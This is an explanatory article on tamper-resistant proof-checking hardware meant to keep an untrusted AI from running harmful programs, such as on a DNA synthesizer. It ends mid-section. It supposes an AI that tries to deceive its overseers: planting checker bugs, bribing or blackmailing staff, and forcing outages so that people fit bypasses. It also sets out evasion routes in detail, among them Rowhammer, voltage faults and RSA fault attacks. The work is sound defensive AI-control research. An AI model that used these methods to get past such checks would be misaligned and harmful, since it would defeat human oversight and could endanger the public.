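# Tamper-resistant hardware for checking proofs and running verified code that an AI cannot manipulate

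## What the checker does and why a small device might be enough

A tamper-resistant checker is a proposed physical device that sits between an AI system and a machine the AI could otherwise operate directly. The checker tests a program or requested action against a fixed written rule, then accepts or rejects it. The machine acts only if the checker accepts. The designers assume that the AI may be far more capable than they are and may be trying to get a harmful program accepted. The AI must therefore have no way to alter or forge the checker's verdict, and the machine must have no way to receive orders except through the checker.

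In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and researcher Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research in California set out the idea for AI safety. They call the paper a manifesto, which is fair because it describes an approach but leaves much of the engineering open. It starts from the fact that finding a proof can be very hard, while checking one is mechanical.

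### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 is the answer takes a few seconds. The person checking does not need to know where the factors came from or whether the source was honest.

Formal proofs are lopsided in the same way. A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise symbolic language, where each statement is either an axiom (a starting assumption fixed in advance) or follows from earlier statements by one of a few permitted rules. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. If we crudely assume that each extra symbol doubles the possibilities, a proof of length $2n$ is one of $2^{2n}$ candidates. Good mathematicians, human or AI, are good at guessing useful halfway points, and such a guess splits the task into two searches of $2^n$ candidates each. For $n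 = 20$, this reduces about a trillion candidates to about two million.

A proof checker reads each line of a proof and confirms that a rule permits it, so it never has to guess. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, whose checker is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. AI systems have learned to do the work of searching for proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022.

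A proof checker lets people use work from an AI they do not trust, because it rejects any proof that contains an invalid step. A hostile AI can still waste people's time or withhold a proof it has found, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted, provided that the axioms are consistent and the checking program has no bug. The checker also rejects safe programs for which nobody has found a proof. A program with a valid proof can still have hazards that the theorem's statement does not cover.

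### The 2023 proposal

The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. In this approach, a program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification, which is a formal statement of what a program or action must satisfy. Early uses were modest and included type safety, the guarantee that a program never treats one kind of data as another, such as an ordinary number as a location in memory. Tegmark and Omohundro think machine learning now allows much more ambitious specifications, because it can discover proofs too complex for people to construct.

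They divide the work into four jobs: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People control the specification, with help from AI, and AI can do the other three jobs. They forbid AI to write the proof checker, because a single planted flaw in it would let the AI pass any program. People then need to understand only the specification and the checker, not the proof, which may be enormous.

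Under this scheme, the AI usually delivers ordinary software. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to help discover algorithms and proofs, but they think the finished, proven programs will mostly not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. They describe this view as controversial. Their claim that conventional code could replace powerful networks without a loss of performance is a conjecture, and much of the larger vision depends on it. A checker for a single laboratory machine does not depend on that conjecture, because ordinary software already controls such machines.

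The proposed "provable contract" would extend the guarantee from software to the physical world. It is secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a specification before allowing it. The idea is modeled on the blockchain "smart contract", which uses cryptography to ensure that agreed code runs as written before a payment goes through. A provable contract would do the same for a drone, a factory or a graphics processor that runs AI models. A second layer, the "provable meta-contract", would control who may change the rules, for example by requiring a defined vote before anyone updates a specification. Without such a layer, an attacker could bypass the checker by replacing the specification.

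Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is probably the only way to avoid existential risk from AI. Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in all models of a theory has a proof, and computers have finitely many states. So if a safety property has no proof, some way of violating it must exist, and a capable enough AI may find it.

This is true of a mathematical model of a finite machine, but it implies less than it seems to. A single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, so a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find, and an attacker may likewise be unable to find a violation that exists. The theorem also applies only to the model, while the attacker can work on the actual chip. The argument is a good reason to prefer a proof wherever one is available, but it does not establish that every system without one will be broken.

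### One cycle, at a DNA synthesizer

A DNA synthesizer is a laboratory machine that builds strands of DNA from a sequence supplied as text. A few of the sequences someone might order would produce parts of a pathogen. Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to operate only with a proof of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a broader paper that Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored, lists a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early targets.

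Suppose an AI system has written the synthesizer's control program, $P$. It takes a customer's order $x$ and returns either a sequence for the machine to build or a refusal. Biosecurity experts have drawn up a list $H$ of hazardous sequences, together with an exact test for whether a given sequence matches an entry on the list. A narrow specification could then be:

$$\forall x \;\; \forall h \in H: \quad \neg\,\mathrm{match}(P(x),\, h)$$

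In words, the program never returns a sequence that matches anything on the list, no matter what order it receives. Testing cannot establish this, because a laboratory might try a million orders and miss one that produces a match. A proof covers every possible order. One cycle then runs as follows.

1. The AI submits $P$ and a formal proof that $P$ meets the specification.
2. The checker works out for itself, from $P$ and the specification stored inside it, which theorem needs proving. If it left that to the AI, the AI could attach a flawless proof about some other, harmless program. The proof checker, which is the program inside the device, then goes through the proof line by line and stops at the first line that does not follow.
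3. If every line passes, the checker signs an acceptance. It does so with a secret key, a long random number that never leaves the device. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and the secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce one without the secret key. The signed message includes a fingerprint of $P$, a short number computed from the program's full text, so an acceptance of one program is useless for another.
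4. The synthesizer's firmware, the built-in software that drives its pumps and valves, confirms the signature and recomputes the fingerprint. If both are right, it runs $P$. In every other case, including silence from the checker, the synthesizer stays idle.

Checking a long proof takes time, but the device has to do it only once per program, since the system can record which programs have passed. Tegmark and Omohundro also allow for checking actions in real time. The AI would then submit each DNA sequence with a proof that it matches nothing on the list. That theorem is far simpler, but the synthesizer needs a fresh signature for every job.

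The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be trustworthy. Here it includes the specification with its list, the proof checker, the circuit that runs the checker, the secret key, the enclosure that senses intrusion and erases the key, and the firmware in the synthesizer. It does not include the AI, the company that trained it or the data centre where it runs. This raises the hope that a small device might be enough, since a careful person can read a few hundred lines of code but nobody can inspect a large neural network and vouch for it.

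The 300-line figure makes the checker look somewhat simpler than it is. Those lines need a Python interpreter, an operating system and a processor to run, and anyone relying on a device built that way would have to trust all of them. A proof about a program also depends on a formal account of what each machine instruction does, and a mistake there does as much harm as a mistake in the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "the core of security in this system rests on the hardware that checks proofs," and they leave both a formal theory of tamper detection and a framework for provably compliant hardware as open problems.

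A year later, *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) still listed those problems as work to start. It proposed projects on tamper-evident sensors, secure memory and verifiable computing units, and suggested a provably unpickable mechanical lock as a demonstration. One commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 that by the end of 2026 either nobody would have tried to make the lock, or the attempt would have failed in design, in manufacture or because someone picked the lock. The lock is a good test case because it is much simpler than a chip, yet a proof about it still has to connect mathematics to a physical object that someone can tamper with.

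### Guaranteed Safe AI and the ARIA programme

Dalrymple and colleagues place the 2023 proposal in a wider family of approaches they call guaranteed safe AI. Each approach has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. No output reaches the world until the verifier has approved it. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from Level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which offers a formal guarantee with a proof concise enough for people to read. Ordinary formal proofs, which people can't read, are at Level 9. They consider Level 9 sufficient, again because the program that checks the proof can be so short. The family also includes weaker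 guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of failure, so the device described here is one strict kind of verifier, built into hardware.

In this framework, much depends on the choice of specification. The list-matching rule for the synthesizer concerns only the program's inputs and outputs, so it needs almost no model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader specification in their own DNA example, which would reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accept those that benefit health. That requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and any errors in the model carry over to the proof. By their bound, if the model errs with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error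 rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability is about 37%, and a perfect checker would not raise it. Whether anyone can write an adequate specification for a biology laboratory is disputed.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into related work through a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the 2024 paper, was the programme's first director. Its original plan, from early 2024, was close to the idea of a checker that governs a machine. The aim was to show frontier AI doing useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

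That plan changed in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme, but he had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed, since general-purpose models would probably acquire many of the needed skills anyway. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools instead. She adds that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely, a reason that matters more for the checker.

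Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027, and Dalrymple advises it. Its main product is an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software and other artefacts. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects in this area, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, a category that would include a DNA synthesizer.

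The new plan keeps the 2023 division of labour, in which AI searches and a small trusted program checks. Ammann observes that as proofs multiply, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still audit. She also points out that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in front of them rather than another, which is the problem the fingerprint in step 3 addresses. Her thesis includes processor designs and firmware among the things the toolkit might one day verify, but it does not include a tamper-resistant checking device among the programme's goals.

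## What the checker must protect against

The DNA synthesizer should run a program $P$ only if $P$ meets the specification now in force, $S$. The checker secures this through a chain of four implications:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P \text{ runs} &\Rightarrow \text{the synthesizer holds a valid signature for } P\\
&\Rightarrow \text{the checker made that signature}\\
&\Rightarrow \text{the checker accepted } P \text{ under } S\\
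&\Rightarrow P \text{ meets } S
\end{aligned}
$$

An attacker needs to break only one of the four arrows, so a checker must have the properties that keep all of them intact. The easiest way to see why each property matters is to consider a checker without it.

### What goes wrong at the synthesizer

The verdict must be correct, which here means only that the proof checker never accepts a bad program. Suppose the checker has a bug that lets one kind of invalid step through. The AI can then write a program that returns a sequence on the hazard list, attach a proof that uses the bug, and receive a genuine signature. The synthesizer builds the sequence even though the rest of the device works as intended. Rejecting a safe program is also an error, but it endangers nobody.

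The verdict must apply to the exact program that is about to run, and it must still be valid when the program runs. If the firmware fingerprints one copy of the program and then loads another, the AI can swap the copies between those two steps. An acceptance can also become outdated. Suppose the checker accepts a program in January and biosecurity experts add a new pathogen to the list in March. The January signature is still mathematically valid, although nobody has proved anything about the new entry. The signed message therefore has to include the version of the specification, and the synthesizer needs a reliable way to determine which version is current. The synthesizer also has to discard its record of accepted programs whenever the list changes.

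The checker must be the only device that can produce an acceptance. This requires a sound signature scheme and a secret key, and the key can leak even if the scheme is sound. A stolen key is worse than most bugs, because the thief can sign any program from anywhere and the checker has no record of it. If the manufacturer had put the same key in every checker, an attacker who opened one and extracted the key would compromise every synthesizer that trusts it.

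The synthesizer must have no way to act without the checker's approval. If it has a service port that lets an engineer work the pumps and valves directly, an AI that reaches the port over the laboratory's network can bypass the checker and build anything the machine can make. The checker also can't control other synthesizers that were never fitted with one. Those would have to be covered by law or by the kind of global industry standard that Tegmark and Omohundro call for.

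If the checker fails for any reason, the request must be refused. The checker will sometimes lose power or receive a malformed proof that it never finishes reading. If the synthesizer ran whenever the checker gave no answer, perhaps because somebody wanted to keep the laboratory running during outages, the AI could get around the check by crashing the checker.

### The reference monitor

Several of these demands are more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of specialists how to stop a malicious user from taking over the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor. This mechanism intercepts every attempt by a program to access anything outside itself and checks it against a list of what the program's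 user may do.

Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that every access go through it, and that it be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that people can be sure are complete. He limited its size because there is no basis for certifying a system as secure unless someone can establish that the mechanism works in all cases and that nothing goes around it.

Anderson's example of a failure was a Honeywell mainframe, the HIS 635, with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the confinement lapsed whenever the operating system did something on the user's behalf, such as reading a file, so some accesses escaped the monitor. The operating system could not itself qualify as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. Several teams of testers had broken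 in, but Anderson argued that if such a team fails to break in, the security of the system is still unknown.

The 1972 requirements cover much of what the checker needs. People have good reason to believe a checker's verdicts only if its program is small enough to verify. Tamper-proofing protects the signing process, and requiring every access to go through the monitor rules out the service port. But the checker differs from a reference monitor in ways that create extra work. A monitor decides on each access as it happens, but a checker examines a whole program once, so its result can become outdated while the synthesizer relies on it, possibly for months. A separate checker also has to send its verdict somewhere, so it needs a key to sign it, whereas a monitor inside a computer can simply block an access.

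Anderson also assumed that the hardware works. He wrote that faults had caused few security problems in practice, which was reasonable for accidental faults, but attackers can cause faults on purpose. Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, reported that briefly disturbing a chip's power supply or clock could make it execute the wrong instruction and so skip a check. The 1972 concept also left physical security and the protection of communication lines to other, existing techniques. These omissions are a large part of the problem for a checker that faces a hostile AI.

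### Routes of attack

The table lists the main ways to break the chain. Its last column shows which ones an AI could carry out with only a data connection and which require physical access to the hardware.

| Route | What happens at the synthesizer | What an AI can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious input | The AI submits a program or proof that triggers a bug in the checker | All of it, through the channel meant for submissions |
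| Shared hardware | Software under the AI's control runs on the same chip as the checker and reads or disturbs its work | All of it, if the designers let the two share a chip |
| Leaked signals | The checker's timing, power use or radio emissions reveal its key | It can measure timing over the connection; measuring power or radio usually takes an instrument nearby |
| Physical access through human helpers | Someone opens the enclosure, disturbs the power supply or rewires the link to the synthesizer | It can recruit and instruct; a person or robot does the work |
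| Manufacture | Someone plants a hardware trojan in the design or the chip | It can alter design files if it helps write them or breaks into the designers' computers; changing the silicon takes access to a factory |
| Updates | A new hazard list or firmware version arrives with a hole in it | All of it, if it obtains the update key; otherwise a person must approve |
| Deception of operators | Staff approve a weak specification or switch on a maintenance mode for what seems a good reason | It can do the persuading; the staff take the step |

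Designers can prevent attacks through shared hardware by giving the checker its own chip. An AI can still attack through the inputs, because the checker has to accept submissions to be useful, and the AI can keep trying new ones for as long as it does. Designers can only reduce this risk, by making the input format simple and the program that reads it small.

Attacks through people are harder to judge. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that advanced AI will be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and point out that giving a small group great power makes its members targets. Such attacks may not take unusual skill. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 routes by which attackers could obtain AI companies' research secrets. Experts consulted for the study rated spying through people as highly feasible for every grade of attacker,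 from amateurs to leading states. That result applies only in part to the checker, because employees know research secrets and can reveal them in conversation, whereas nobody needs to know a checker's key. But staff have access to the room, the service port and the update process, and an attacker can use staff to tamper with any of these.

How much a helper can do depends on how long the helper is alone with the device. Anderson and Kuhn call unsupervised access the critical question. Their example is the security module that banks used for handling customers' PINs, which was essentially a computer in a safe, with switches that erased the keys when someone opened the lid. A service engineer could have defeated it over two visits, but banks did not worry much because they kept the modules in watched computer rooms and closely controlled service visits. A checker in a guarded data centre could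 have similar protection, but one bolted to a synthesizer in a customer's laboratory would have to rely almost entirely on its enclosure.

### Grading the attacker

No device resists everyone, so engineers specify which attackers it should resist. Anderson and Kuhn pass on a scale that IBM engineers published in 1991:

- Class I attackers are clever outsiders. They may know little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment, and they usually exploit a weakness that already exists.
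- Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialised training, good instruments and potential access to most of the system.
- Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists, design new attacks and recruit insiders.

The scale assumes that knowledge, equipment and money rise together, but an AI could have the expertise of a Class III team and no microscope. Even in 1996, attackers could get access to equipment they couldn't afford to buy. Anderson and Kuhn noted that machines for modifying chips cost several million dollars, but attackers with small budgets could rent time on them, and students sometimes got access to professional laboratories through their projects. An AI with money might also be able to hire such a laboratory, and the technicians wouldn't need to know what they were working on.

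*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, provides a finer scale. It examines how AI companies could stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 routes of attack and defined five security levels, each matched to a grade of attacker. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs. SL2 is for professionals who make a moderate effort, and SL3 is for criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hacking groups. The most capable countries can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. SL5 should stop those countries' top-priority operations, each of which may take the equivalent of about a thousand specialists.

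The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation using it was to succeed, generally against an ordinary technology company with basic defences. They disagreed more about states than about less capable attackers. They broadly agreed about software attacks, but much less about leaked signals, physical intrusion, supply chains and spies. These routes matter most to a hardware checker, so the scores give its designers only rough guidance.

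SL5 is the natural target for a checker that faces a very capable AI, but it requires less than provable security. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes SL5 as a posture that could "plausibly" thwart the operations it is meant to stop. The standard's first revision concentrates on things that organisations must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware procurement. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and want proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack, but nobody can currently give such a proof for a real device.

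RAND's levels also address a different problem, the theft of model weights, and some of the defences depend on the weights being very large. One SL4 measure is hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At one byte per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 32,000 years to get out. At that rate, a typical 32-byte signing key would take 32 seconds. A checker therefore has to prevent leaks entirely, because slowing them down isn't enough. RAND's analysis also leaves out attacks that corrupt a system without stealing anything, such as one that makes a checker give a wrong verdict.

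Work on AI chips is closer to the checker's situation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that would compute only while they hold a valid licence, much as the synthesizer runs only with a valid signature. It concludes that such chips would need to resist physical attack by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states. The attacker may be the chip's owner, who has it in his own building and can take as long as he likes. A laboratory that wants to use its synthesizer without restrictions would be in the same position, whether or not an AI encouraged it.

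### What to assume about an AI

Tegmark and Omohundro suggested in 2023 that designers assume every future general AI can hack systems and break codes as well as the best human hackers. This is sensible for software, because finding a bug in a proof checker takes reading, reasoning and many attempts, all of which an AI can do without a body. The advice needs qualifying for codes, because intelligence alone does not make it feasible to forge a signature from a sound scheme. An attacker usually does better to look for a mistake in the program that uses the scheme.

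AI also changes what the grades mean. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers with few resources. RAND's 2024 study, which Nevo also worked on, cautioned that its scores described feasibility at the time and probably understated the threat, since states keep their best methods secret. Those scores are a poor guide to what a small group with a strong model can do now. Designers should assume a top-grade attacker for any route that consists of sending and receiving data.

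Physical attacks need to be judged separately from software attacks. In all the chip attacks that Anderson and Kuhn describe, people worked at a bench with the device in front of them. An AI's success at breaking into networks would be little evidence that it could open a tamper-sensing enclosure without setting off the sensors, because that takes either a skilled accomplice or a dexterous robot, plus time alone with the device. This limit may not be permanent, but it means that guards, cameras and controlled visits are still useful against an attacker that may be far better than the defenders at software.

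### Refusing when in doubt and staying available

The four arrows do not guarantee that a safe program will ever run, since a checker that rejects everything satisfies them. A useful checker must also accept some programs promptly. The rule that every failure leads to refusal makes this harder, because anyone who can cause a failure can stop the machine.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately trigger components that erase keys or destroy parts when they sense an intrusion, just to disable the device. An AI that wants a hazardous sequence may gain a lot from stopping the synthesizer this way if staff respond by bypassing the checker. *Protection of Information*, a set of notes on classic principles of computer security, recommends denying access by default, but also warns that users will find a way around protection they find too inconvenient. If the checker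 stops working every week for no visible reason, somebody will eventually fit a bypass.

A tamper sensor can go unused even when no attacker has disabled it. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smartcard chips with a circuit that detected an abnormally slow clock, a sign that someone might be stepping through the chip's operations one at a time. But the clock also fluctuated wildly whenever a card powered up normally, which caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the circuit. It left the circuit to application programmers, few of whom used it, so most cards got no protection from it.

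If a checker has ten tamper sensors and each gives a false alarm once in a thousand days, the device will average $10 \times 365/1000 \approx 3.7$ false alarms a year. If every alarm erases the key, someone must install a new one three or four times a year, and each visit gives a dishonest or deceived technician an opportunity to compromise the device. Making the sensors less sensitive reduces the number of visits but makes the sensors more likely to miss a real intruder.

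Using several checkers can help. Suppose that each checker is out of service with probability 1% and corrupted with probability 1%, independently of the others. If the synthesizer has two checkers and accepts a signature from either, it will rarely be idle, but the chance that a corrupted checker can let a bad program through roughly doubles. If it requires both signatures, those effects are reversed. With three checkers and a rule that any two must agree, the probability that too many are out of service is

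$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

and the probability that enough are corrupted to pass a bad program is the same. Both are more than thirty times lower than for a single checker.

Three identical checkers do not fail independently under attack, because they have the same bugs and an AI that finds one bug can use it on all three. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this problem when they recommend networks of devices. They cite John von Neumann's lectures on building reliable machines from unreliable parts, which treat failures as random, and ask for a version of the theory that covers deliberate attack. The three checkers would need different designs from different teams, which triples the amount of hardware and software that people have to verify.

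Some security measures also unavoidably make a system less convenient. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running AI models at SL5 that uses one-way data links and as few features as possible. Its drawbacks include limited connectivity and fixed software. A synthesizer could work under similar restrictions, because an idle synthesizer is harmless and stopping it usually does nothing worse than delay an order. But a drone in flight can't safely stop when its checker stops responding. It would have to carry a landing program that the checker accepted before take-off, and the specification would have to cover the switch to that program.

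## Why an ordinary microprocessor is not enough

Suppose programmers have written a bug-free proof checker and installed it on an ordinary server. They know only that the program behaves correctly on a model of the server, in which memory returns whatever a program last wrote to it, every instruction does what the manual describes, and a program can read only what the operating system allows. Real processors break each of these rules under some conditions, and researchers have repeatedly found ways for software to create those conditions. The proof checker can then accept a bad program or leak its signing key, even though its code is correct.

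### Rowhammer

A server keeps most of its working data in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), where each bit is a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every cell many times a second. The cells lie in rows, and opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. Researchers first described this effect, called Rowhammer, in 2014. The operating system's access rules don't prevent it because the attacker never accesses the data that changes.

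Memory has become more vulnerable as manufacturers have packed the cells closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of row openings needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4.

One flipped bit could be enough to let an AI make a pathogen on the DNA synthesizer. If the checker stores each DNA letter of the hazard list as two bits and the rule forbids only exact matches, a flip changes one letter of one entry. The real pathogen sequence is then no longer on the list, and the AI can supply a valid proof for a program that produces it. Attackers usually target page tables instead, which record which parts of memory each program may use. A flip there can give an ordinary program access to all of memory, including the signing key.

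Manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh, a circuit that detects rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers learned to evade it by also opening decoy rows. DDR5, the next generation, at first seemed much safer. *TFL* (2026), a paper about flipping bits in language models, notes that the first successful attack on DDR5 worked on only one of ten memory modules.

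In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how the improved circuit behaves. The circuit has few blind spots, and an attacker has to stay synchronised with thousands of refreshes to exploit them. Their program detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing. It flipped bits in all 15 modules they tested, and on a PC with default settings it gained full administrator control in as little as 109 seconds. They tested only SK Hynix modules because reverse-engineering the defence took so much work, and they warned against assuming that other makers' modules are safe (SecurityWeek, *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*).

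Phoenix can also be used to attack RSA-2048 keys, a common type of signature key, belonging to another user's virtual machine on the same computer. *Researchers discover critical DDR5 RAM vulnerability codenamed Phoenix that avoids Rowhammer mitigations* (Solca, 2025) reports that 73% of the modules were vulnerable to this. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, which nobody can feasibly factor. Flipping one bit gives a different number that may be much easier to factor, and anyone who factors it can compute a matching secret key without reading the original one. If the synthesizer's firmware kept the checker's public key in ordinary DRAM, an attacker could forge acceptances this way without access to the checker.

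Error-correcting memory is the usual defence on servers. It stores a few extra bits with each block of data, enough to repair one flipped bit and to detect two. The clearest evidence of its limits comes from graphics processors (GPUs), where Lin and colleagues flipped eight bits on an Nvidia card in 2025. A single flip cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by up to 80%.

Nvidia advised customers to switch on error correction. *GDDRHammer et GeForge* reports that in April 2026 two other teams used bit flips in GPU memory to take over the whole host computer.

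*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated error correction as well. It produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, at least 4,500 times the rate of the 2025 attack. With so many flips, some fall close together. Three flips in one 16-byte block can produce the same check result as a single flip elsewhere, so the error-correcting circuit changes a fourth bit and reports a successful repair. With error correction switched on, the researchers found one such case on an A6000 card, along with 94 double flips that the card detected but could not repair. Both kinds let them take over the host. After detecting a double flip, the card kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough for the takeover because it needed less than one.

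A checker does not need a GPU, but the 10-millisecond gap is still relevant because detecting an error protects the verdict only if the checker stops before it uses the damaged data. GPUThor produced no bit flips on the newer cards or the other memory types that the team tried.

The fixes so far are partial. Tripling the refresh rate stops Phoenix but slows the computer by 8.4%, according to SecurityWeek, and Solca advises against it because it can make a system unstable. *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (Antipov, 2026) reported in October that AMD had slowed DDR5 memory as a precaution, although nobody knew of a real attack. A more thorough fix is to count how often each row opens and pause when any count gets too high. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes an approved industry standard for such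 counters, but adds that current DDR5 systems do not support it. Nobody can add the counters to memory already in use.

### One bit or thirty-two

The checker has to store the result of its examination in memory before it signs anything. The simplest way to store it is as one bit, with 0 for reject and 1 for accept. If that bit flips from 0 to 1, the checker signs a program it rejected, using its genuine key.

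A designer can instead represent the two results by complementary 32-bit words, which differ in every position:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{accept} &= 10100101\;10100101\;10100101\;10100101\\
\text{reject} &= 01011010\;01011010\;01011010\;01011010
\end{aligned}
$$

The signing code treats any other word as a rejection. To turn reject into accept, an attacker must flip all 32 bits, 16 from 0 to 1 and 16 from 1 to 0. That is far beyond what memory disturbance has achieved. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 places across their four cards where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes, and only two where three did.

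The longer word protects the stored result, but the program still has to test that word. The processor compares it with the accept pattern and records the outcome in a one-bit flag. The next instruction reads the flag and jumps either to the signing code or past it. If a fault makes the processor misread the flag or skip the jump, the program may sign no matter how many bits the word has.

Rowhammer can cause this kind of failure too, because DRAM also holds the program's instructions. On Intel and AMD processors, the codes for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit. Phoenix found that a third of the memory modules it tested were open to an attack that alters sudo, the Linux program that decides who may act as administrator, using a test much like the checker's.

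The checker could test the word twice. Suppose an attacker can make the processor skip a test with probability $q = 1/1000$, independently each time, and can try once a second. The attacker then gets past a single test after about 17 minutes on average, and past a pair of tests after about 12 days. It helps more if the checker also erases its key whenever the word passes the first test and fails the second. The attacker then gets only one chance at the second test, so the probability of ever succeeding is $q$, no matter how many attempts the attacker makes at the first.

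This calculation depends heavily on the two tests being independent. One long disturbance might affect both, so designers would run them some time apart and write them differently. The rule also gives an attacker a way to disable the checker, as does a tamper sensor that erases the key.

### When the processor computes wrongly

Making a processor skip or garble an instruction used to require equipment attached to the chip. Plundervolt, an attack published by European researchers in December 2019, did it with software. Modern processors let software adjust their voltage to save power. At a lower voltage, signals travel through the circuits more slowly, and if a signal arrives after the next clock tick, the processor records a wrong result. The researchers used an undocumented control on Intel chips to lower the voltage just enough to corrupt some multiplications while the rest of the computer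 kept running. They recovered secret keys from programs inside Intel's secure enclave this way. Intel responded with updates that let computer makers lock the control.

Plundervolt showed that software can change the physical conditions under which other software runs. The attack requires administrator control, so an attacker targeting a checker would first need to gain that control with something like Phoenix.

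One wrong multiplication can expose an entire key. To save time, many programs compute an RSA signature $s$ of a message $m$ in two halves, one for each of the secret primes $p$ and $q$, and then combine them. The public key consists of $N = pq$ and an exponent $e$, and a correct signature satisfies $s^e \equiv m \pmod N$. If a fault spoils only the half that uses $q$, then $s^e - m$ is still divisible by $p$ but no longer by $q$, so

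$$\gcd(s^e - m,\; N) = p.$$

Anyone who sees the message and the faulty signature can do this calculation in an instant. The standard precaution is to verify each signature with the public key before releasing it, which takes little computation. A checker should do this even if nobody is attacking it, because errors also occur in processors without an attack.

In the best-known case, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found in 1994 that Intel's Pentium sometimes divided incorrectly. Five entries were missing from a table built into the processor. The chip gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, but it eventually offered replacements, which cost the company $475 million. The estimate assumed more or less random numbers, whereas an AI that knew of such a bug would choose numbers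 that trigger it. A proof checker can avoid this bug because it doesn't need fractional arithmetic, but it has to compare values and read memory, and bugs in those operations could still affect it.

The Pentium bug affected every chip of the design. In 2021, Google engineers reported that individual processor cores in their data centres silently gave wrong answers, although other cores of the same model worked correctly. They found a few such cores per several thousand machines. Some had passed the manufacturer's tests and developed the fault later. One core made a consistent mistake when encrypting and reversed it when decrypting, so data it had encrypted came back intact when decrypted on the same core but as gibberish when decrypted on any other.

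A checker that repeats its work on the same core would miss some errors. Running the proof checker on two cores and comparing the results would catch a fault in either, and using processors of different designs would also catch most design bugs like the Pentium's. The circuit that compares the results has to work correctly, but it can be very simple.

### Reading the key through speculation

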